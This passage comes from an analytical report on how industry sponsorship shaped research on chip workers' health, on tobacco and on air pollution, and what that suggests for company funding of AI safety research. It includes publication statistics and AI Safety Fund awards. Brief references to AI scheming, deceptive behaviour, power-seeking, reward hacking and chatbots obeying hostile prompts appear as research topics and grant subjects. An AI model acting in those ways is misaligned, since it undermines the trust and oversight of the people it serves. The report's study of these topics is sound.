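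Women in fabrication who handled neither photoresist chemicals nor a fluoride etching mixture had almost the same risk of miscarriage as other employees (a ratio of 0.98). If something about the rooms in general, such as shift work, had raised the risk, it would have affected these women too. IBM's study also found that the risk rose with exposure to glycol ethers. Schenker and colleagues concluded that these solvents probably caused miscarriages and advised companies to reduce exposure.

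This is a very clear case of an industry paying for research that found against it. According to Simpson, American companies pledged to stop using the chemicals but failed to make sure that their Asian suppliers did the same. The study drew its workers from the sponsors' 14 companies, so it never included women at those suppliers.

### Fifteen years to an answer on cancer

The Davis researchers also asked 3,175 workers about other health problems. They had little money for this part, so they used questionnaires about symptoms and illnesses instead of medical tests. A survey of current employees is a poor way to detect cancer because people who become seriously ill often stop working.

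The industry association later gave Vanderbilt University $7.5 million for a study of cancer deaths. The study came out in 2010, 15 years after the Davis results. According to Evertiq's *No increased cancer risk for cleanroom workers*, the researchers examined the records of 100,081 people who had worked for American chip companies between 1968 and 2002. They found no increase in deaths from cancer overall or from any specific type, and no difference between cleanroom workers and other employees.

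The finding may well be right. The study was very large, and comparing workers within the same industry avoids the problem that employed people are healthier than the general population. But only 14,280 of the workers had started before 1983. Some cancers take decades to develop, so many of the others may have started too recently to have died of one. The study also counted only deaths, so it would have missed workers who developed cancer and survived.

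The delay made the eventual result more reliable, because a study in 1995 would have had even fewer cancer deaths to analyse. But it also left workers without an answer, and the industry largely decided for how long, because it held the employment records and controlled the funding. An independent panel can protect a study only after the sponsor has agreed to it, so it cannot prevent this kind of delay.

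The association's president emeritus, George Scalise, said the results underscored "the effectiveness of programs and practices" that protected workers. The study had not tested those programmes, so low cancer mortality could mean that they worked or that the chemicals posed little cancer risk to begin with.

### Good science that seldom mentioned smoking

Tobacco companies gave university researchers more freedom than the chip makers did, and learned much less about their own product. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and a public relations adviser, John Hill, founded the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how Hill convinced the company heads to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to spread doubt about the link between smoking and disease.

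Hill's firm wrote in an internal memo that year that the purpose was "reassurance of the public". *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, an April 1996 investigation in Science, quotes the memo and describes what the council later funded. Five companies provided most of the money, in proportion to their revenues. By 1994 the council had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers.

A board of prominent scientists reviewed the applications. The council promised grant holders complete scientific freedom and encouraged them to publish. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who served on the board for ten years, said that undue pressure never came up. Another member, the cancer virologist Peter Vogt, compared the board's reviews to those of the US National Institutes of Health.

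Most of the research had little obvious connection with smoking. Researchers studied how genes switch on and off, how cells respond to signals and how certain genes turn cells cancerous. The council's president, James Glenn, told Congress that three grant holders had later won Nobel Prizes. One of them, Baruj Benacerraf, said the council had supported other members of his department, not him. Another, Harold Varmus, said, "I didn't want them coming out and laying claim to me." He had taken the money in the 1980s because the laboratory was deeply in debt.

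The board could fund little research on smoking without anyone ordering it to avoid the subject. Suppose it receives 100 applications, 90 on basic biology and ten on the effects of cigarettes, and funds the best 20 on scientific merit alone. If quality is similar in both groups, about 18 awards go to basic biology. The companies only need to set a remit broad enough to attract the 90 applications on basic biology. With a narrower remit, such as how much each extra cigarette a day raises the risk of lung cancer, the same board would have funded very different research.

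The council did fund some research on smoking through "special projects" that the companies and their lawyers selected without the board's review. It passed about $18 million to 139 such projects between 1966 and 1991. An industry lawyer wrote in a 1978 memo that some of them were meant to find scientists who could testify for the companies in court or before legislators.

In 1992 a federal judge, Lee Sarokin, said that the tobacco industry's ordinary grants were "generally unrelated to the core health issues", while its special projects were "directly relevant to the hazards of smoking". He concluded that the industry had put the sensitive work under lawyers so that it could claim legal privilege over unwelcome results. Theodor Sterling, the special project researcher who received the most money, said that the work had been entirely independent and that until recently it had not been clear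 that lawyers were involved.

The companies benefited from the ordinary grants even though the findings were not about tobacco. When a class of ten- and eleven-year-olds wrote to RJ Reynolds about the dangers of smoking, the company replied that the industry had set up the council to look for any harmful effects and that scientists still did not know what caused the diseases linked to smoking. A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital found that the council had exploited researchers' reputations without interfering in their work, and the hospital then barred its staff from taking the money. Using the grants for public relations in this way is an example of the kind of distraction that O'Connor and Freeborn describe.

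The council did occasionally fund research that hurt its sponsors. In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, published council-funded work showing that smokers had more heart disease than non-smokers. The council did not stop publication, but it issued a press release saying that the study had not suggested cause and effect and that smoking "may or may not be hazardous". Friedman called the release inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder.

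A legal settlement ordered the council to close in 1998, and a 2006 verdict barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. *Old ways, new means* documents how individual companies started their own research programmes soon after the closure. In one of these, Philip Morris used peer review and claimed no control over publication, but kept final approval of the awards.

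The stated purpose of the Philip Morris programme was to support changes to cigarettes that might make them less harmful. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes how the president of a Texas medical school stopped a pathologist there from applying, on the grounds that the programme existed for the company's benefit. Unlike the council's basic biology, the programme's research was about the product, but it covered how to make cigarettes safer and not whether to sell them. A grant on deployable robustness similarly funds work on how to improve a chatbot, but not on whether the company should have released it.

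### Car makers and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the health effects of vehicle emissions. It typically gets half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates those emissions, and half from the companies that make or sell vehicles and engines in the United States (28 of them in 2000). An independent board governs the institute and sets its priorities. One committee of scientists oversees the research, and another reviews the results.

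This structure faced a hard test in the late 1990s. In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, which used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17%. Both linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which come from burning fuel. In 1997 the EPA used the two studies to support new limits on them.

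Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers refused because they had promised participants confidentiality. When Douglas Dockery, who led the Six Cities analysis, went to Washington to explain this to Congress, protesters in white lab coats accused Harvard of hiding "secret" data. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* reports that the protesters worked for an industry-backed group. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis and agreed to share their data with whichever team it selected.

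The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000) describes how the institute limited its sponsors' influence. The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. Industry and other interested parties could suggest questions early on through an advisory board. A second panel, which had not overseen the work, then reviewed the findings, and the institute published the panel's commentary alongside comments from the original researchers.

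Krewski's team first checked samples of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a relative risk of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with the original 1.26, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society data, compared with 1.17. The team found a few errors in how the original researchers had classified or included participants, but correcting them made no material difference.

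The team then tested whether other factors could explain the result. Most of the variables it added, such as physical activity, marital status, income and the number of hospital beds, made little difference. Several tests weakened the association between fine particles and deaths but did not eliminate it. In the Six Cities data, the association dropped substantially once the team allowed for the general decline in fine particles during the study. In the American Cancer Society data, it fell when the team accounted for changes in the cities' populations. Accounting for the tendency of neighbouring cities to have similar pollution and death rates also reduced the estimated effect of fine particles, as did including sulfur dioxide, a gas that had its own association with mortality.

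Groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries led the campaign against the original studies, according to Inside Climate News. A body half funded by car makers then confirmed the findings. But the car makers had not paid for the original discovery, which came from a federally funded study. They also had less at stake than the tobacco companies, because cars were not the only source of the pollution studied. Coal and wood smoke also contain fine particles, and power stations emitted most American sulfur dioxide.

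The Health Effects Institute has since funded research closer to its sponsors' interests. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* describes a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic congestion had done little. The institute calls this "accountability" research because it examines whether a rule achieved its purpose. An AI equivalent might test whether a law requiring safety evaluations had changed which models companies released.

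Mixed funding and careful research don't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA would stop counting the economic value of better health when it set pollution limits. Governments that sponsor research also have their own interests, which can change with an election.

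### What the designs had in common and where they differed

The tobacco council is best treated as two arrangements, because its ordinary grants and special projects worked so differently:

| Arrangement | Who paid | Who chose the topics | Who controlled the results | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Research Corporation | Chip companies, with some public money | Member companies | Consortium shared them with all members | Chip technology and trained staff |
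| Davis study of chip workers | Trade association | Trade association, after an earlier finding | University team, with an academic panel reviewing | Evidence of harm |
| Tobacco council's grants | Tobacco companies | Scientists, within a broad remit | Researchers | Basic biology, little on smoking |
| Tobacco council's special projects | Tobacco companies | Companies and their lawyers | Lawyers sought legal privilege | Work the industry hoped to use in court |
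| Health Effects Institute's reanalysis | EPA and vehicle companies | Institute, at the request of the data's owners | Institute, after separate review | Confirmation of harm |

In both cases where the research produced evidence against the sponsor, independent scientists chose the research teams. But independent scientists also chose the tobacco council's ordinary grants, and the tobacco researchers were also free to publish. Neither independent selection nor freedom to publish can by itself explain why those two cases turned out differently.

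A more important difference was how narrowly the research question was defined. The Davis team had to find out whether fabrication work was associated with miscarriage, and the Ottawa team whether two published results were correct. Whatever they found, both teams would have answered a question about their sponsors' conduct or products. The tobacco council's board could spend its whole budget on excellent science without addressing such a question.

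Both questions were also hard to avoid because Digital Equipment had already announced its miscarriage rate and the EPA had already used the air pollution studies. The tobacco companies faced similar pressure after a 1953 paper linked smoking to cancer, but they responded with a broad research programme. Public pressure can therefore lead to either kind of fund, and the wording of a fund's remit is an early sign of which kind the sponsor has created.

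How much a bad result would hurt the industry may matter even more than the design. Chip companies could replace the suspect solvents and go on making chips. In the Davis study, a related group of solvents, the propylene glycol ethers, did not show the same rise in risk with exposure, and animal studies had found them less toxic. Car makers could fit cleaner engines. Tobacco companies had no comparable fix, because the harm came from using the product as intended. An industry that expects to be able to afford a fix is more likely to agree to an independent panel, so lower stakes may explain part of the panel's apparent effect.

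The same reasoning applies to questions within AI safety. A finding that a chatbot obeys certain hostile prompts resembles the solvent result, since the company can usually fix the fault and keep selling the product. A finding that companies cannot safely release their most capable models at the current pace would be closer to the tobacco case. Sponsors will probably be more willing to accept independent oversight of research on the first kind of question, even if both kinds concern severe harm.

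If AI companies nevertheless wanted to apply the Davis model to a question about developers themselves, such as whether they have released models that failed their own safety tests, they would pay into a common fund. A panel of academics would write the question down, choose a team by competition and guarantee publication. The companies would also have to hand over test results and release decisions. The Davis researchers needed access to about 50,000 workers and dozens of production areas, and no panel could have replaced that cooperation, although a government with legal power to demand records could.

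The AI Safety Fund is more like SRC than the Health Effects Institute, because the companies' own Frontier Model Forum now manages it. This arrangement need not bias any single study, and SRC supported research well beyond its members' immediate products. But a study of a question the companies would rather avoid can get money from the fund only if an organisation they set up approves it.

A one-off panel does not solve the problem that repeated funding creates. In PR Watch's *Manufacturing Uncertainty*, Anthony Robbins, a former director of the US institute for occupational health research, says that even under good arrangements researchers understand that "future funding depends at least in part on the results". The Health Effects Institute reduces this risk for individual researchers because its committees decide who gets the next grant. The institute itself then faces the risk, because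 it has to keep its sponsors willing to pay.

### Why four cases cannot give a rate

These cases are not a random sample. The miscarriage studies are well known partly because they found something, and the tobacco council's special projects became public through lawsuits and leaked documents. If industries had set up 50 independent panels and only two had produced findings against their sponsors, those two would still be the ones people wrote about. Studies that a company considered but never commissioned leave even less evidence.

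Larger comparisons can better show how often sponsorship goes with favourable results. Lab Manager's *Public Health Researchers Paid by Industry or Military* describes a University of Illinois at Chicago analysis of studies on chemical and physical hazards at work and at home. Authors with a financial conflict of interest were less likely to report a risk, and the association was strongest where the lead author worked for the military. The analysis covers only published results, so it doesn't measure how many hazards went unstudied, which matters more for AI safety.

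## What publication records show about company money and AI safety topics

Paper counts can show which questions a field neglects, but they are evidence about sponsorship only if they include data on who funded the work. Some studies of AI research count papers by company staff, some count papers that acknowledge company funding, and some count authors with any financial tie to a company. The results range from about 10% of papers to more than 80% of professors, so it is easy to quote the wrong figure.

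A professor who interned at Microsoft in 2012 and has relied on government grants ever since would have a company tie, but their papers would neither acknowledge company money nor come from company staff. A colleague with an Amazon award also has a tie. The colleague's papers count as company-funded only if they acknowledge the award, and they don't count as papers by company staff either way.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, puts an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. A paper by three professors with OpenAI grants would not get an asterisk. Funding acknowledgments are the closest measure of co-funding, but the most detailed evidence on safety topics covers research by company staff.

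### Papers that acknowledge company money

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It took each paper's funders from Scopus, a publication database that extracts them mainly from acknowledgements. About 10% of the papers acknowledged company money, 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funders, and the rest named no funder.

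The company-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016, peaked at 11% in 2020, and fell to 9% by 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies had begun to release research on their own websites and on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. That could explain a fall in papers with company authors, since the count does not exclude those papers. It is a weaker explanation for a fall in professors' papers, because professors still need conference papers to get hired and promoted.

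Language processing accounted for 31% of the company-funded papers, computer vision for 27%, and research on the web and information retrieval for 3%. These differences mostly reflect the size of the subfields. Companies funded 11% of language processing papers, the highest share of any subfield but barely above the average. Companies therefore did not heavily favor any one of the five subfields.

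The subfields are too broad to test any of the rival claims about AI safety. A paper on defending chatbots against hostile prompts and a paper on gender bias in translation would both count as language processing. Gnewuch and Ruas did not sort papers by safety topic, and their data end in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

They found larger differences in how often other researchers cited the papers:

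| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Multiplying the number of papers by their mean citations gives company-funded work about 22% of all citations, more than twice its 10% share of papers. If researchers choose topics partly by following well-cited work, company money could affect the field's direction more than its share of papers suggests. But some of these citations are to tools such as PyTorch, a programming library that Meta created, which researchers cite whatever they are studying. Companies may also choose to fund academics whose papers would have been well cited anyway.

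Gnewuch and Ruas report another comparison that exaggerates the gap. They say 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which a group has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number tends to give smaller groups higher percentages.

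For example, a group with 100 papers that have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 citations has an h-index of 50, equal to 50% of its paper count. A group with two papers at each of those levels is cited just as often per paper, but its h-index is 67, about a third of its paper count of 200. The medians in the table avoid this problem.

Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups. The tendency to cite papers from the same group was even stronger in the other two groups, so this is weak evidence that company-funded research is insular.

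### How much the acknowledgements miss

Some company-funded papers do not mention the funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, does not require a conflict-of-interest statement. Researchers who publish at these conferences have to declare their interests when they publish in academic journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers on technology whose authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests.

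Research on social media gives a rough idea of how much company money AI papers may leave unreported. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties for half of the papers it studied, but only one in five disclosed any. If AI papers under-reported company money to the same degree, the true share of papers with such funding for 2018 to 2022 would be about 25%, not 10%. This is only an illustration, because the social media figures cover other ties as well as money.

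Acknowledgements can also omit computing credits and access to models, which matter more in AI than in most fields. Scopus did not cover NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, so Gnewuch and Ruas used another conference instead. They treat their count as a lower bound.

Missing acknowledgements would distort a comparison of topics as well as the total. Suppose one company funded 100 safety papers, 60 on robustness and 40 on alignment. If half of the robustness papers and all of the alignment papers list the funding, a reader would count 30 on robustness and 40 on alignment. The company would then appear to favour alignment, although it paid for more work on robustness.

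### Professors with any company tie

The largest figures come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They counted professors as directly funded if they had received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology or AI companies at any point in their careers. A broader measure also counted doctoral and postdoctoral funding and any past work for a company, including internships and consulting.

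| Professors whose history they could establish | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The Princeton CITP post gives the same figure, 84%, for professors who receive industry funding. If the post's figure comes from this study, the post describes the result too broadly, because the study covers four elite universities and its 84% includes people whose only tie was an old internship.

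The percentages also leave out 118 of the 267 professors, because Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish whether those 118 had received direct funding. The share for all computer science would be 29% if none of them had and 73% if all of them had.

The figures for ethics researchers attracted particular attention because these researchers might be expected to criticise the companies. They were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, as one would expect if companies gave money to prominent AI researchers without singling out those who wrote about ethics. The gap in the broader measure, 97% compared with 88%, amounts to about three people in a group of 33.

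Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a company that pays researchers can decide what they study, even without meaning to manipulate them. Their data show how widespread the opportunity for such influence was, but they did not compare the topics of funded and unfunded professors. They also found that 10 of the 17 opinion pieces they examined on AI and society in Nature and Science had at least one author with a financial tie. Gnewuch and Ruas later described this result as covering papers in top AI journals, which greatly overstates the importance of a very small sample from two general science journals.

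### Companies that sponsor conferences

Companies also pay for the events where AI researchers present their work. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) covers 172 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024 and 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies. The share of conferences with a company sponsor rose from under 50% in the early 2000s to over 70% in the second half of that decade.

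The money was spread unevenly. Between 2015 and 2024, conferences on machine learning and computer vision gained many sponsors, and one vision conference in 2017 had over 100. At conferences on the theory of computation, the number of sponsors per event did not grow significantly over the whole 25 years, and the number of different companies that supported them fell markedly. Fewer than a fifth of the companies provided 80% of all sponsorships.

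If sponsors treat AI safety the same way, its most theoretical research would attract less support than work on current models. But sponsors did not consistently favour technical subjects over social ones. Wang compared a ranking of conferences based on their corporate sponsors with one based on citations. Conferences on human-centred computing, which studies how people use computers, ranked higher by sponsorship than by citations, while cybersecurity and privacy conferences ranked lower.

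Sponsorship is less directly connected to research topics than a grant is. A company may sponsor a conference to recruit students or advertise its products, while academic reviewers choose the papers. Organisers can still affect what researchers discuss. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for a large technology company. The exception had organisers from banks. Wang counted sponsors but did not record the papers' topics, so the study cannot show whether a conference's programme changed after a sponsor arrived.

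### What company staff publish about severe risks

For safety topics, researchers have mainly studied what the companies publish themselves. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse and assigned each of the 80 papers to one topic:

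| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately creating misbehaving models to study | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

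Robustness made up only an eighth of the papers, which counts against a simple version of the product claim. But the largest category also has clear commercial value. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend users.

Robustness research may also be more common inside companies than in their publications. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model can help attackers defeat the defence. A company might therefore study robustness intensively but publish little of that work, while publishing interpretability research because it carries less risk and helps attract staff.

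Delaney and colleagues considered whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its systems more useful. They expected companies to remain less interested in interactions between AI systems, safety by design and models deliberately built to misbehave. Work on power-seeking has a particular commercial disadvantage. A supply chain manager wants an AI agent that pursues a goal persistently, and some ways of preventing the agent from seeking power could make it less persistent.

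Companies have stronger incentives to work on safety evaluations, but Delaney and colleagues warn that they may design tests that are too easy to pass. Outside researchers funded by a company could also have an incentive to make their tests easy if the company prefers to work with lenient testers. A grant for evaluation research can therefore address severe risks and still serve the sponsor's interests.

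The study excluded research on AI governance and on systems already in use, so it cannot show how much companies wrote about deployment harms or their own release decisions. It also had no university comparison group, so the mix of topics it found may not be distinctive to companies.

### How company and university papers differ

Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with those from six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 9,439 papers they collected, 1,178 were about safety and reliability.

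To find papers on safety or reliability, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "alignment" and "testing", and dropped the papers without them, roughly half of the collection. An AI model then checked whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, which removed most of the rest. Finally, a model placed each paper in one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

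The sorting may contain many errors. Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models for the sorting in different places, and they do not report how often the model's labels matched those of human readers. Each paper could also be assigned only one category. A study of whether training against racial bias makes a model less honest could reasonably count as either ethics or alignment, and the category chosen would affect the result.

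For most of the analysis, each institution received credit for its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. This method prevents papers with many authors from counting several times, but it gives the lead researcher the same weight as a minor contributor.

As companies shifted their research towards alignment and testing, they published little on ethics and bias, which remained much more prominent at universities. Policy and governance, the category most likely to include developer-level questions, was a low priority for companies throughout. After adjusting for authorship, safety and reliability made up 16% of companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of universities', so companies were not avoiding safety in general.

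Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight areas of risk. The rates below divide their counts by the total number of papers from each group, about 3,578 from universities and 1,527 from companies:

| Risk area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
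| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Together, these areas accounted for 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. Strauss and colleagues describe the companies' neglect as severe, but universities also published little on these subjects. If companies had matched the university rate, they would have produced about 93 papers instead of 67.

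The gap was also limited to certain subjects. Companies published about a third as often as universities on misinformation and 40% as often on medicine. They published at similar rates to universities on disclosure and effects on users' behaviour, and twice as often on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors. The accuracy result fits the product claim better than the laboratory claim, because customers notice these faults immediately.

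A keyword search measures these subjects only roughly. The medical search used "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper on cancer patients and include one on scheduling hospital staff. Only 26% of the medical papers it found were also in the safety and reliability group. The behaviour search included "reward-hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. Reward hacking is often a laboratory problem and need not involve users.

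The totals also depend heavily on Google DeepMind, which in this data includes the rest of Google. It accounted for 63% of the companies' generative AI papers after the authorship adjustment, while Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about 8%. The rates in the table could therefore mainly reflect Google's priorities, even if Anthropic and OpenAI had quite different ones.

### Why companies favour laboratory work

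Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. One is commercial incentives, including the risk of lawsuits, and the other is the view that catastrophic risk lies in the model itself. A researcher who accepts that view will study a model's goals before release, while one who worries about misinformation needs to know what people do with the model afterwards.

They did not test these explanations against each other. One test would be to compare Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI with Microsoft and Meta. All five have commercial reasons to avoid damaging findings, but Delaney and colleagues point out that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important founding motivation only for the first three. If Microsoft and Meta neglected deployment harms just as much, commercial incentives would be the more likely explanation.

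The philosophy also doesn't explain a difference between companies and universities well. Strauss and colleagues argue that it spread to academia through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford, and both universities are in their comparison group. It could still have affected companies more strongly, but the paper doesn't measure how many researchers in either group held these views.

Companies may also study deployment harms without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind had slowed its publications to protect its competitive position. A company with a large team working on misinformation could have no papers on the topic in the data. Outside researchers would still lack the findings, but because of secrecy rather than a lack of interest.

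Universities' research on testing was not clearly closer to everyday use than companies' research. When Strauss and colleagues asked AI models to examine the testing papers, the models classed only 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with systems after release, with a roughly even split between companies and universities. Academics may share the companies' interest in laboratory tests, or they may lack the data on real users needed for anything else.

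The evidence on company staff supports the laboratory claim better than the product claim. Their work on alignment grew, and they published less than universities on bias, misinformation and medicine. But the categories do not separate product improvements from work on severe risks. "Alignment" covers both making a chatbot more helpful and stopping it from seeking power, while "testing and evaluation" includes making models robust to minor changes. Companies could have shifted towards the kind of robustness that deployed products need without changing the totals for these categories.

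### From company staff to the academics they fund

The topics a company's employees study are an uncertain guide to the university research it funds. A company with 100 staff working on alignment and nobody working on misinformation might fund alignment research at universities, because its staff can judge the proposals and use the results. It might instead fund misinformation research, because it has no team working on that. Its staff would publish the same papers in either case, so lists of the awards it makes are a better guide.

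Other funders can also create a difference between company and university papers. Delaney and colleagues wrote their study partly to help governments and charities avoid duplicating the companies' work. If those funders respond by supporting neglected topics at universities, academic research will differ from company research because the funders deliberately filled a gap. The difference would not be evidence that academics preferred those topics without outside guidance.

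Papers co-written by company staff and academics are another indirect clue. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two major AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found 1,919 with both company and academic authors. From 2012 onwards, about 80% of these joint papers had an academic first author, which suggests that companies did not usually lead the writing.

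Yamauchi and Katsurai then trained a language model to recognise the joint papers from their abstracts. If company involvement strongly affected the content, the model should have been highly accurate. With equal numbers of joint papers and papers without company authors, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The two groups therefore differed a little, but not enough for the model to tell them apart reliably.

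This result gives the shared-priorities claim some support for AI research as a whole, but it does not show that the two groups would look alike within AI safety. The model compared papers on every AI subject, from planning to computer vision, and might not have detected a shift from one kind of safety research to another. The comparison also grouped papers by whether they had company co-authors, so the group without them could include work by professors with company grants.

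Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities. If company staff influence which topics academics study, they probably do so more often through grants, hiring and widely cited papers than through joint projects.

A more recent count of safety research does not identify who funded the papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet available.

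The two communities mostly worked separately. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same category. This matters for industrial selection because a sponsor that supports only safety researchers would reach a largely separate group, few of whom would use the money, students or equipment for research on bias and fairness.

Combining two of these datasets would show whether papers with company money were more likely to be about safety than those with public money. Gnewuch and Ruas recorded who funded the papers, and Roytburg and Miller recorded which ones were about safety or ethics. Both datasets cover five of the main AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, ACL and EMNLP) from 2020 to 2022. With finer topic labels, a researcher could also make the comparison separately for robustness, alignment and deployment harms.

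The match would still miss undisclosed grants, and it would cover only the years before most of the growth in chatbot research. A before-and-after comparison would also need the dates and recipients of company awards, which have to come from the companies or the universities.

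## What company-backed safety grants and studentships have paid for

Award lists show which projects and researchers company money supported, information that publication records often omit. The two most useful lists come from joint funds, the AI Safety Fund and the British-led Alignment Project. Both pay only for AI safety research, and their projects can be sorted into four groups: robustness, other model-level questions about frontier risk, deployment harms and developer-level questions. Robustness here includes work that measures or improves how well models withstand hostile inputs.

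### What the AI Safety Fund asked for

The AI Safety Fund awarded its first grants by invitation rather than open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money went to "solicited grantees" who were developing ways to test the most capable models. Researchers who wanted to study how companies decide to release their models had no open call to apply to. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* reports that 12 recipients received $4 million in total for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI.

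SecureBio, a non-profit, used a grant from the fund to write the virology test. Its 322 questions, some with photographs or microscope images, test whether a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, so it is the kind of shared test one would expect from a joint fund, given Arrow's argument. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but was withholding them until a review had considered whether publishing them would be dangerous.

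Late in 2024 the AI Safety Fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (text, images or video generated by AI). Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It listed tests of whether models can find and exploit new security flaws, research with psychologists on scams, forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks, and "uplift" studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't. For example, if 30% of people with AI help and 20% of people without it broke into a practice network, the uplift would be ten percentage points. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity described its aims in nearly the same words as the cybersecurity one.

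The cybersecurity call promised that "critical views of AISF funders" would not prevent anyone from winning a grant. But it accepted only technical projects focused on frontier models "and their deployed versions", which excluded most questions about the developers themselves. A scientist who had criticized OpenAI in the press could apply to test its chatbot, but no applicant, whatever their view of the company, could propose a study of its release decisions.

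### The eleven awards of December 2025

The Frontier Model Forum announced the winners in December 2025. Eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, shared a little more than $5 million. Four of the eleven are universities. This table sorts the projects from their titles alone, and "other" stands for other model-level questions about frontier risk:

| Recipient | Subject, going by the title | Group |
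|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Other |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats that mimic proteins | Other |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | Other |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biological risks | Robustness |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their attackers | Robustness |
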